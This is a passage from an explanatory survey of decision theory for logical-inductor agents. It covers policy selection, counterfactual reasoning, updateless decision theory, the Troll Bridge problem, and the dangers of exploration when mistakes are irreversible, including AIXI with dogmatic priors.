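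The two-stage agent's performance depends on the choice of f. If f grows quickly, the early market's prices may already reflect information that the agent would do better to ignore. If f grows slowly, the agent chooses its policy using a market whose prices may still be almost arbitrary. For example, if f is the base-2 logarithm and the market's prices take 1,000 days to become a reasonable guide to policies, the agent won't choose policies sensibly until day 2^1000.

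Demski gives an example in which the market can easily learn too much. Someone writes a program for an agent, examines it carefully, and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting to never existing. An early market that is uncertain whether the agent exists will choose a policy of planting. But it would be natural to give the deductive process axioms about the agent or data from its sensors. If the market can infer from these that the agent exists before it chooses a policy, planting appears only to make the agent worse off.

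Demski calls the method a "dirty trick". It gives no guidance on choosing f, and its results concern only the long run. Years later, Richard Ngo asked in the comments whether a still earlier market, on day f(f(n)), could be used to decide how to use the market on day f(n). Martín Soto answered that additional stages protect the agent from more kinds of harmful knowledge but leave the first decision to an even less sensible market. He argued that no general solution is possible, because designers who knew exactly which information an agent should ignore would already have had to think about that information. An f could still work well for the problems a particular agent is likely to face, and Demski replied that the choice should follow human intuitions about what an agent should ignore.

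Choosing which policies to consider is also difficult. A policy could respond differently to every possible list of market prices. With only 20 sentences, and prices rounded to the nearest 10 percent, there are about 7 × 10^20 possible lists, and a policy has to assign an action to each. If the policy depends on only one price, there are 11 cases, so with two actions there are 2,048 possible policies. Demski expects that an agent could gain a lot by considering policies that depend on a few important beliefs, as NicerBot does. He doesn't say how to identify those beliefs.

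Games are harder to analyse when both players use this method. If a player chooses a policy using less computation, everyone who computes for longer can see that choice. This gives both players a reason to decide early, although early decisions are the least informed. Demski expected outcomes to depend heavily on the players' choices of f. He hoped that additional stages might help against opponents who train the agent by defecting selectively, but has not shown that they do.

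### A test for counterfactuals

In *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018), Stiennon questions whether early exploration lets the later market evaluate actions reliably. Ordinary exploration fails in Agent Simulates Predictor because the predictor can't tell when the agent explores. Exploring early fixes this, but the later market can then predict which actions the agent won't take. As with an agent that never explored, the market can't reliably estimate what those actions would have led to.

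Stiennon turned this into a test that doesn't require a logical inductor. The agent receives a probability distribution, which stands in for the early market, and an observation, which stands in for later learning. For each action, the agent reports a distribution over the utilities the action might bring, and the environment usually selects the action with the highest expected utility. Occasionally, the environment selects an exploratory action instead, and the agent can tell from the observation whether this will happen.

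The initial distribution must correctly describe how the agent behaves, although that behaviour depends on the distribution. As with market prices, a fixed-point theorem is supposed to guarantee that such a distribution exists. Stiennon judges an agent by its utility and by how well its report for the selected action matches the action's outcome.

Suppose, in an invented case with the two bills, that the ten is counterfeit on half of all days and the observation reveals whether it is. An agent that ignores the observation has well-defined estimates, because exploration gives every action a positive probability. But it estimates 5 for both bills and gets 5 on average, when it could get 7.5 by taking the ten whenever it is genuine and the five otherwise. If the agent updates on the observation when the ten is genuine, it learns that the ten is genuine and also that it won't explore. If it would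 then take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero, so it has no conditional estimate for the five.

The two-stage agent partly avoids this difficulty. A policy of taking the ten only when it is genuine uses the later information without needing the later market's estimate of what taking the five would bring. However, the agent can use later information only through policies that the early market evaluates. Stiennon wanted an agent that can make such estimates after it has updated, and left defining it to future work.

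Demski is more doubtful that there is one right answer. From outside a decision problem, we can replace the agent with another one and see what happens. An agent inside the problem can't do this, but it can approximate it by going back to an earlier stage of its own reasoning, when its action was still undecided. Its answer about what an untaken action would have led to depends on which stage it goes back to, and Demski thinks none of these answers is the correct one.

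Some commenters on Stiennon's post objected to exploration itself. One thought that an agent should rely instead on its natural uncertainty about what it will do while it is still thinking. Another pointed out that bandit algorithms also explore. The reply was that a gambler can use the information in later rounds, whereas exploring in a one-time decision only makes the estimates well defined. Stiennon agreed that exploration was a hack, but considered it a separate issue from counterfactuals.

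### A bit that the predictor can't see

Garrabrant's second obstacle shows what choosing a policy early can achieve even when the predictor foresees every exploration. Each day there is a random bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit when it chooses, but the predictor doesn't. The predictor has its own, much more powerful logical inductor, Q_n, and knows exactly what the agent would do for either value of the bit. Before scaling, the agent's utility is

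A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n("A_n = 5" given b_n = 0).

If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus of 100 for being an agent that would take the five if the bit were 0. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus. There are four policies:

| Policy | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the five | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the five on 0 and the ten on 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
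| Take the ten on 0 and the five on 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that knows the bit prefers the ten whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done with a 0, which its present action doesn't affect. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus. Exploration reinforces this preference, since the ten always comes out ahead by 5. The agent therefore always takes the ten and gets 10, although another policy would average 57.5.

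Garrabrant argues that situations like this are common. People who want to keep secrets may have to behave the same way whether or not they have something to hide, even if this sometimes leaves them worse off. Poker players similarly benefit from making strong and weak hands hard to tell apart. The problem also makes the agent unstable. Before it learns the bit, it would like to commit to taking the five if the bit is 0, so it has a reason to replace its own decision procedure.

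Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by choosing a policy using the beliefs the agent had before it made any observations. The two-stage agent similarly compares the averages in the table, because on day f(n) its market hasn't yet learned b_n. When the agent explores the policy of taking the five on 0 and the ten on 1, the predictor can see this, and the early market learns that the policy brings 57.5 on average.

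### Ignoring the result of a calculation

Being updateless is harder when the agent works something out for itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) introduces updateless decision theory with the standard example, counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10.

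The coin can be replaced with a distant digit of π, where even counts as heads and odd as tails. Demski's two-stage agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute. With a slower-growing f, the agent also learns to pay on easier digits, but it then chooses using an even less developed market.

An ideal updateless agent would go back to its original beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest prices may be almost anything. Garrabrant mentions an earlier attempt to solve this with universal inductors, which don't see any proofs but have coherent probabilities at every stage. One can then condition them on proofs, which leaves an original set of beliefs to go back to. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why this doesn't work. A universal inductor is uncertain about which theory describes its world, but not about the results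 of computations. A sequence that follows the digits of π forever has a short description, while one that departs from them after a long time usually needs a long one. So after seeing the first digits, a powerful universal inductor already gives high probabilities to the correct later ones.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether it makes sense to ask what a logical inductor would do if a digit of π were different. Its traders may calculate π by many methods, including some that nobody would recognise. If Omega changes the result only in the calculations it recognises, traders using other methods will still find the true digit. Whether the agent appears to pay then depends on which traders have the most money. The post calls this problem unfair because the reward depends on how the agent thinks rather than what it does.

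The post also suggests that the agent should update on everything that stays the same in the situation Omega imagines, and choose a policy only for what Omega varies. Suppose the agent gets $2 if a certain bit is 1, provided that it would pay $1 if the bit were 0. It can first look at another bit, which matches the first one 75 percent of the time. An agent that is always willing to pay earns 50 cents on average, while one that looks at the other bit and is willing to pay only when that bit is 1 earns 62.5 cents. Looking helps because Omega keeps the other bit fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. If Omega varied both bits, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

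Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a biased coin that Omega tosses several times as a demonstration. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. The agent should ignore the demonstration and always pay if Omega averages over everything it might have seen. This example is more informative than a single function f because it shows how what the agent should ignore depends on what the predictor does. But nobody has yet built a logical inductor that reasons this way about its own calculations.

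One obstacle is that it isn't clear what counts as an observation when the agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the market's whole list of prices as the observation, but a sentence that states all of today's prices is much longer than any sentence the market currently prices. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for such long sentences. Under these rules, today's price of a sentence must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each possible price list is. Learning tomorrow's list then works like an ordinary update on evidence. The rules are still too weak, though, because a market can satisfy them by being certain that its prices will never change.

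*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* examines whether an agent that could reason well about untaken actions could also become updateless, and offers a partial substitute. This approach to Garrabrant's second obstacle therefore depends on solving the first, which exploration was meant to do. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) began a series of posts on adapting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Soto and Demski specified a version of the theory for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues later judged it "not a very good one". They now conjecture that Eisenstat's rules, together with further conditions on how beliefs about short sentences carry over to long ones, would allow a better version.

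## Troll Bridge: an environment that punishes exploration

An exploring agent can be misled because a predictor fails to foresee its exploration. In the Troll Bridge problem, the environment reacts to the exploration itself. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration step. In *Musings on Exploration*, Alex Appel gives staying a utility of 0.5, crossing safely 1, and crossing onto an exploding bridge 0. An agent that crosses because it expects crossing to go well always gets across.

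### A lesson that depends on the first guess

Suppose the agent explores 5 percent of the time and at first expects a utility of 0.3 from crossing. It then crosses only when it explores, and each crossing ends in an explosion, so its estimate falls towards 0. If it had started with an estimate of 0.7, it would have crossed deliberately, received a utility of 1, and kept crossing.

| First estimate for crossing | Usual action | Later estimate for crossing | Average utility |
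|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | stay | 0 | about 0.475 |
| 0.7 | cross | 1 | about 0.975 |

The agent that usually stays does worse than one that never explores, which would get 0.5 every day.

With the two bills, exploration ruined the wealthy trader who bet against the ten, but here it enriches a trader who bets that crossing will go badly. If the trader sells a contract on "U_n > 1/2" given crossing for 3 cents, it keeps the 3 cents whenever the agent explores. The low price is accurate, because the agent only crosses when it explores. Traders who predict that a deliberate crossing would be safe can't profit from being right, because a contract conditional on a deliberate crossing is void every day.

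Abram Demski doesn't consider this trap the main point of the problem in *Troll Bridge*, his write-up of results by Sam Eisenstat. He notes that an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without reasoning about logic, can escape the trap by starting with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing. The troll could make failure certain by also punishing every crossing that a history of safe crossings doesn't justify. But then no agent could ever make a first safe crossing, so refusing to cross would be sensible.

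In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski sets two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could cross safely. The versions that pass both tests involve agents that reason about proofs.

### A proof that the bridge will explode

Eisenstat's original example had no troll. He presented it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* to refute Scott Garrabrant's idea about what would happen if an agent took an action it does not take. The payoffs are ten times Appel's. In terms of the bridge, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, that is, it proves a contradiction. The agent looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that crossing brings 1. It crosses if it finds one and otherwise stays.

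The argument uses Löb's theorem again: if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. Here P is the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes". With Eisenstat's agent and Appel's payoffs, Demski's version of the argument runs like this:

1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing brings 1. So there are proofs that crossing brings 1 and that crossing brings 0, and together they prove that the agent does not cross.
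3. But Peano arithmetic can also check that the agent's search succeeded, which proves that the agent crosses. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the programs of the agent and the troll, so Peano arithmetic can carry them out itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that crossing brings 1, so it stays.

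Demski doesn't object to the decision to stay, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that needs a proof of safety can't get one. He finds the agent's belief about crossing strange. The agent is certain that the bridge would explode, when one might expect it to be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Eisenstat traces the error to the second step, which infers from the agent's crossing that its search for a proof must have succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. The inference is logically valid, but we don't normally reason this way when we imagine a different action. In a causal diagram, we would cut the links between the action and its causes, change the action, and follow only its effects. Eisenstat's example shows that logic still lacks a good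 counterpart to this operation.

Garrabrant suggested using proof lengths as a substitute. If "A implies B" has a short proof and "A implies not B" has only much longer ones, then B is what would happen if A were true. Eisenstat's example is a counterexample to this too. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to some length limit. There is a short proof that crossing does not bring 1, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Peano arithmetic can also prove that crossing brings 1, by running the agent, finding that it stays, and using the rule that an if-then statement with a false condition is true. But any such proof must be longer than the limit, because the agent would cross if it found one. Comparing lengths therefore gives the wrong answer, that crossing would not bring 1. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a related measure of distance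 between statements, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

### Whether the reasoning is silly

A commenter restated the agent's reasoning in a way that sounds quite sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means that it proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent concludes that the bridge will explode and that it should not cross.

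Demski replied with an example from chess. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only bad players endanger their queens, that a bad player would bungle the next three moves, and that the move is therefore a mistake. This reasoning is circular if the only reason to think the move is bad is that whoever makes it will play badly afterwards. Demski later conceded that it is reasonable to expect bad play after a move that looks bad for independent reasons, and that the agent that needs proofs might be closer to this case. He thought the argument was more clearly wrong for an agent that can weigh risks.

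Another objection is that the proof depends on what the agent does when its search fails. If it crossed by default, step 2 would no longer hold. Demski responds by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to control the consistency of arithmetic, but it still rejects crossing because of a circular argument. The drawback is that the troll has to be designed for each agent, but the example still shows that changing the default isn't a general solution.

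### An agent that could weigh the risk

To extend the problem to probabilities, Demski connects the chicken rule to exploration by a series of small changes:

- If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes it.
- If the action has probability zero, the agent takes it.
- If the action has a probability below ε, the agent takes it.
- The agent takes the action at random with probability ε.

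In each case, the troll punishes the agent for acting for a reason other than expecting a good outcome.

Suppose an agent uses the second rule, otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, and gives probability 1 to everything that has a proof. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero. If "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes" has a proof, the agent expects 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying. It can then cross only because of the second rule, in which case the bridge explodes. The statement is therefore true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one.

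The agent stays, but now this looks like a mistake. As long as its logic is consistent, the zero-probability rule never makes it cross, so the troll never has a reason to blow up the bridge. The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion would be, because it is certain that crossing would lead to one. In Demski's version, crossing safely brings 10 and staying brings 0. If the payoff for an explosion were -0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile with a chance of success as low as one in ten million, but the agent would still stay.

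Demski gives a similar argument for an agent that explores at random and faces the problem repeatedly. He claims that the argument also works for an exploring agent with a logical inductor, but he omits the proof. If he is right, a high initial estimate for crossing protects this agent only for a while. The agent may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof against crossing and stop crossing.

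### What the argument needs from the market

The argument works with a market only if a proof moves the price decisively. If "crossing leads to an explosion" had a proof but the conditional expected utility of crossing stayed above 0.5, the agent would still cross deliberately, and the bridge would hold. The statement would then be false despite having a proof, so nobody could prove that a proof of the statement makes it true.

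In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Paul Christiano suggested testing this with a trader who starts with 90 percent of the money and wants the agent to cross. Demski answered that such a trader would immediately lose its influence in a market that raises a statement's price to 1 as soon as the market has a proof of it. He was less sure about the standard market, where the price moves towards 1 quickly but not immediately.

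Appel worked through both cases in *Passing Troll Bridge* and thinks the agent probably ends up staying if prices jump to 1. He found that a proof can have almost the same effect in the standard market, because budgets limit only a trader's possible losses. Buying a statement that already has a proof carries no risk, so the budget doesn't limit the order. Even a trader with very little money can wait for the proof and then place the largest order it can write down. That order can grow doubly exponentially with the number of days, so it eventually exceeds any fixed fortune.

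Appel concluded that this also invalidates an argument that different logical inductors can settle on different bills. If he is right, a poor trader can overpower Garrabrant's wealthy trader as soon as "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 1" has a proof. Appel suspected that a sufficiently unusual order of proofs could make any given logical inductor settle on either bill.

### A market that responds less to proofs

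Appel's solution limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell, even when a trade carries no risk. The limit depends on the trader's budget and past results, so a poor trader can no longer overwhelm a rich one just because a proof has appeared.

He adds a rich trader, called the enforcer, that buys shares that pay out after a safe crossing. It starts buying when they cost less than 51 cents and would spend all its money by the time they cost 50.5 cents. As long as it has money left, the expected utility of crossing is at least 0.505. The enforcer begins trading only once the estimate for staying is reliably below 0.505, so the agent crosses.

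The other traders can push the price down only by selling to the enforcer for at most 51 cents, and they owe a dollar for each share when the agent crosses safely. If one crossing in twenty ended in an explosion, they would lose at least 44 cents per share on average. Appel therefore expects the enforcer to remain profitable if it starts with enough money. The agent would then cross except when it explores.

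The argument isn't a complete proof. Appel treats the pseudorandom explorations as truly random. He also assumes that proofs of safe crossings don't arrive systematically later than proofs of explosions, because otherwise the enforcer could run out of money while waiting for its winnings. Finally, to show that the other traders have almost no chance of ever becoming as rich as the enforcer, he relies on an unproved relative of the gambler's ruin theorem (a gambler who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke).

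Appel's market is not a logical inductor. A trader can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on statements that already have proofs, because the prices of those statements approach 1 too slowly. But Appel says every theorem in the logical induction paper still holds, because the traders in the proofs never need to make large trades relative to their wealth. Even so, he called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected a proper one not to need exploration steps.

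Demski objects that this solution has no principled justification. Market prices that respond more closely to proofs are better by any ordinary standard, since other traders can make free money from prices that respond slowly. Yet this improvement would lead the agent to make a worse decision. He grants that the loss from slow prices may be small, but the theory of good reasoning provides no reason to accept it. The enforcer makes the objection stronger, because whoever includes it must already know that crossing is a good idea.

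### Doubts about one's own proofs

Demski argues that even an uncertain agent has to accept a proof when it finds one, so if the argument for an explosion is valid, the agent's probability of getting across falls to zero. He was replying to readers of his post who thought that an uncertain agent would simply cross, because it wouldn't need a proof of safety if it thought it had a 99 percent chance of getting across.

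A later commenter asked what "has a proof" means for an agent with limited computing power. If it means only that a proof exists, the agent may not have found it and could still cross deliberately, which breaks the argument. If it means that the agent's own search can find the proof, the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the search covers only finitely many statements. Demski answered that the theorem has a version for proofs of limited length, but admitted that this version needs further assumptions because a limited search may miss the right proof. The proof for logical inductors is also missing, so his claim that an agent with a market must eventually stop crossing seems plausible but unproven.

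Probabilities can block Löb's theorem in another way. Demski reports Eisenstat's observation that the theorem fails if "has a proof" is replaced by "has a probability of at least 0.95". One reason is that probability can be lost at each step of an argument. If A and "A implies B" both have proofs, then so does B, but if both have a probability of 0.95, B may have a probability of only 0.90. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with a related point, that the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for agents deciding whether to trust their successors doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. This isn't enough to get the agent across the bridge, because the Troll Bridge argument concerns statements with actual proofs, and the agent would have to remain unsure about those.

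The agent might also avoid finding the proof by limiting how long it thinks about the problem. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still as unreliable as those of the two-stage agent's early market.

### Whether the troll is unfair

Appel thinks Troll Bridge is a poor argument against exploration steps, because a troll can be designed to punish almost any way of exploring. If a bandit algorithm sometimes picks a machine at random, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the choice is random. If an algorithm instead adds a bonus to an option's score for the information it would provide, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever that bonus is large. Appel suspects that even a person might learn never to cross if the bridge exploded whenever they thought, "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens."

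Appel compares exploration to a randomised controlled trial, which reveals a treatment's effect because the treatment is assigned for reasons unrelated to that effect. A troll that reacts to the assignment makes the trial useless. Appel argues that we shouldn't expect an agent to perform well in an environment that removes this independence, because learning about causes depends on it.

He initially made an exception for Thompson sampling. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it considers each one, and acts as if that hypothesis were true, so it has no separate exploration step. A commenter replied that a troll can still target the agent because its temporary beliefs are random. Appel pointed out that the original troll relies on there being two distinct reasons to cross, which Thompson sampling lacks. But he agreed that a troll could blow up the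 bridge whenever the agent crosses without ranking crossing highest.

For example, suppose the agent gives a 30 percent probability to the hypothesis that the bridge always holds and 70 percent to the hypothesis that it always explodes. Staying has the higher expected utility, 0.5 compared with 0.3. The agent still crosses about 30 percent of the time, and the first time it does, the bridge explodes, which rules out the safe hypothesis. If the agent had instead started with a 70 percent probability that the bridge holds, crossing would have had the higher expected utility, and the first crossing would have ruled out the hypothesis that the bridge always explodes. Thompson sampling therefore avoids the problem with the original troll but can still have it with a modified one.

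Appel's complaint seems fair for the learning version, and Demski largely agrees with it. It is less convincing for the version with the zero-probability rule, where the agent never acts on the rule that the troll punishes and only its own proof keeps it from crossing. Demski concedes that even this version might be too hard, and that we may have to accept that agents get it wrong. He still doesn't want to abandon the chicken rule, because agents without it are vulnerable to spurious proofs, a much more common problem.

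### Conditional beliefs as counterfactuals

The agents that fail at Troll Bridge all evaluate an action by adding "I take this action" to what they know and working out what follows. Demski compares this to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Similarly, these agents refuse to cross the bridge because crossing would be evidence that their reasoning is broken.

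One response is to keep counterfactual beliefs separate from conditional ones. Suppose a proof of "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes" doesn't automatically change the agent's counterfactual estimate of the value of crossing. If that estimate is 1, the agent would cross even if there were such a proof, and the bridge would hold because the agent had a good reason to cross. The argument therefore fails, and no proof of an explosion appears. The agent's conditional estimate can then also be 1, so the two kinds of belief agree in reality and differ only in the imagined case where the proof exists.

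Demski wants an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree because he thinks that if they differ, someone can set up bets that are sure to take the agent's money. He considered whether the troll could instead punish any crossing based on such a difference. In his view, this would punish everyone who doesn't reason like an evidential agent, and evidential agents don't cross anyway, so the agent would no longer seem to have a way across. A commenter raised a harder question about where the counterfactual estimate comes from. An unchangeable belief that crossing brings a payoff of 1 would solve this problem, but it isn't a method for forming beliefs.

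Separate counterfactuals can also be hard to correct. In Demski's example, a version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. Suppose the agent believes that its choice doesn't affect what is in the closed box, but it takes only that box and gets $10. It then concludes that taking both would have brought $11, though it would really have brought $1. A trader who bet on $1 probably loses the money for good, because a bet on a counterfactual, unlike a conditional contract, isn't void when the agent does something else.

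Demski therefore suggests a new kind of conditional contract that is still void if the agent doesn't take the action, but whose price doesn't have to follow proofs about the action. The usual contract can't do this because a trader assembles it from ordinary shares. Once "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes" has a proof, a share of "the agent crosses and U_n > 1/2" is worthless, and the conditional price is zero. The new contract would be a basic item on the market, and its price could stay high if crossings kept turning out well. This would mean giving up the rule that a conditional probability is a ratio of two ordinary probabilities. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but it could also cross because the contract prices favoured crossing, which is enough to block the argument. Demski thought someone might already have worked out such a contract for logical inductors,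 but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly reconstruct it.

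## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

Appel turned against exploration steps because of irreversible actions, not because of Troll Bridge. The usual argument for exploration rests on the assumption that a bad action loses the agent only one day's utility. In *Musings on Exploration*, he lists three actions that an agent should not explore: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when near the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits.

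His argument has two premises:

1. An agent that never stops exploring takes every available action infinitely often.
2. Some available actions destroy the value of all later decisions.

The agent will therefore certainly ruin itself, since one such action is enough. The first premise is hard to give up, because a wealthy trader who discourages a good action loses an unlimited amount only if the agent keeps taking that action. A designer could make the second premise false by removing the dangerous actions from the agent's options, but would have to know in advance which they are.

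### Why slower exploration doesn't help

Suppose one action is fatal, and the agent explores it at random with probability 1/2 on day 1, 1/3 on day 2, and in general 1/(n + 1) on day n. The agent survives the first two days with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the first N days with probability 1/(N + 1). Its chance of surviving 1,000 days is one in 1,001, and this keeps falling towards zero as the days go on.

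If every exploration rate is below 1, the agent has some chance of surviving forever exactly when the rates have a finite sum. But a finite sum also lets the wealthy trader survive. The table assumes that the agent explores a fatal action and a good action at the same rate. It also assumes that the trader bets against the good action by selling one contract a day, and loses 97 cents each time the agent explores that action.

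| Rate on day n | Chance of never taking the fatal action | Trader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | unlimited |
| 1/(n + 1) | 0 | unlimited |
| 2^(−n) | 29 percent | 97 cents |
| 2^(−n)/100 | 99 percent | about 1 cent |

A diagonal clause with a fixed ε makes exploration deterministic, but the agent still takes the fatal action sooner or later.

Ideally, the agent would keep exploring the good action and never try the fatal one, but it can't tell them apart because both have a low conditional price and no track record. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't observe beforehand which is which.

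Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general version for reinforcement learners that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in every environment with computable probabilities. If the true environment offers no way of getting close to the maximum reward forever, such an agent must try everything. If it stopped trying some plan, it would be ignoring an environment that has looked the same so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to follow a plan that has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving k separate attempts is at most 0.99^k, which tends to zero. It can avoid this only by losing access to such plans, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter count as being incapacitated.

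As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful.

### What a daily score leaves out

The standard problem for logical inductors gives each day its own utility, U_n, so it doesn't count irreversible damage to later days. Suppose one button brings a utility of 1 today and 0 on every later day, whatever the agent does then, while another brings 0.9 and has no lasting effect. An agent that compares only today's expected utilities presses the first button, even without an exploration step. Over 1,000 days it gets a total of 1 instead of 900, even though no other action would have brought more utility on the day it was taken.

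Plaut and colleagues criticise a similar way of scoring reinforcement learners, which compares an agent's performance only with the best it could still do from its current situation. By this measure, an agent that has entered hell counts as a success, because nothing it does there makes a difference.

Appel concludes that the standard setting is the wrong one for studying exploration, and that utility should accumulate over time. Accumulating utility would probably create a new problem for a market, because a bet on the total utility of many future days takes much longer to settle than a bet on U_n.

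### Exploring for information

Appel proposes instead that the agent explore only when it believes the action won't lead to an irreversible loss and expects the information it gains to be worth more than any temporary loss. He models this on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff's theory of prediction to action. It considers every computable environment, usually giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and updates these weights on what it observes. It then chooses actions to maximise its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. It has no separate exploration step, because the expected reward already includes the value of learning.

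Cohen and colleagues give an example with a much smaller set of possible environments. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and it spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting days. Each day's reward counts for 10 percent less than the previous day's, and we scale values so that a reward of 1 every day forever is worth 1.

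Always taking the safe action is worth 0.5. Trying the other action once at the start, and returning to the safe one if it pays nothing, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore. If it tries the second action on day 100 and gets nothing, however, the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up for good. If the action would have started paying on day 1,000, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

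This agent also takes danger into account. If the first attempt could permanently reduce all rewards to zero, it would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of that was below about 15 percent. An exploration step would take the action however high the chance was.

Valuing information would also help with the two bills. Suppose the agent adds up its utility over 1,000 days and believes that the ten is worth the same every day. If the wealthy trader holds the conditional price at 3 percent, trying the ten lowers the agent's expected utility today by 0.47. But it also gives the agent a 3 percent chance of learning how to gain another 0.5 on each of the next 999 days, which adds about 15 to its expected utility. To stop the agent from trying, the trader would have to hold the price below about 0.1 percent or bet that taking the ten would ruin all the following days.

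### A prior that makes exploration look fatal

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a belief of this kind can control AIXI. For any computable policy, however bad, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter construct a prior, which they call dogmatic, that gives this environment most of the weight while still giving some weight to every other computable environment.

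Suppose the prior gives the punishing environment a weight of about 99 percent. Departing from the policy is then worth at most about 0.01, even if it would bring the maximum reward in every other environment. AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While it does, the punishing environment makes the same predictions as a normal one, so no evidence reduces its weight. For example, if AIXI's task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

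Like the wealthy trader, the dogmatic prior survives because the agent never tests it. When Solomonoff's method is used only for prediction, switching programming languages changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its errors can determine what it observes.

Leike and Hutter note that adding an exploration component reduces the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends Thompson sampling. But exploring brings back the danger. Leike and Hutter say that one such agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues' result applies to both BayesExp and Thompson sampling.

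Appel doesn't expect imaginary traps to matter much in practice. A law of nature that takes effect only when the agent takes one particular action makes a hypothesis longer, and each extra bit halves its weight. Most real dangers also leave evidence elsewhere, so one can learn about nuclear war from small tests and models, and about a dangerous particle accelerator from experiments at lower energies. This is a good reply if the prior is sensible, but a dogmatic prior comes from a programming language in which the imaginary trap has a short description. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but know of no successful definition of a natural one.

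Vanessa Kosoy argued in the comments that Appel still underestimates traps. A simple hypothesis might describe something that deliberately predicts well until a critical moment and then tries to manipulate the agent. Nothing the agent has seen before that moment would count against the hypothesis.

### Asking an adviser

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proposes letting the agent hand a decision to an adviser when an action might be a trap. Kosoy starts from a case like Heaven or Hell. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 every round, while taking action b even once reduces all later rewards to 0. In another, a and b are swapped, so no algorithm can do well in both without help.

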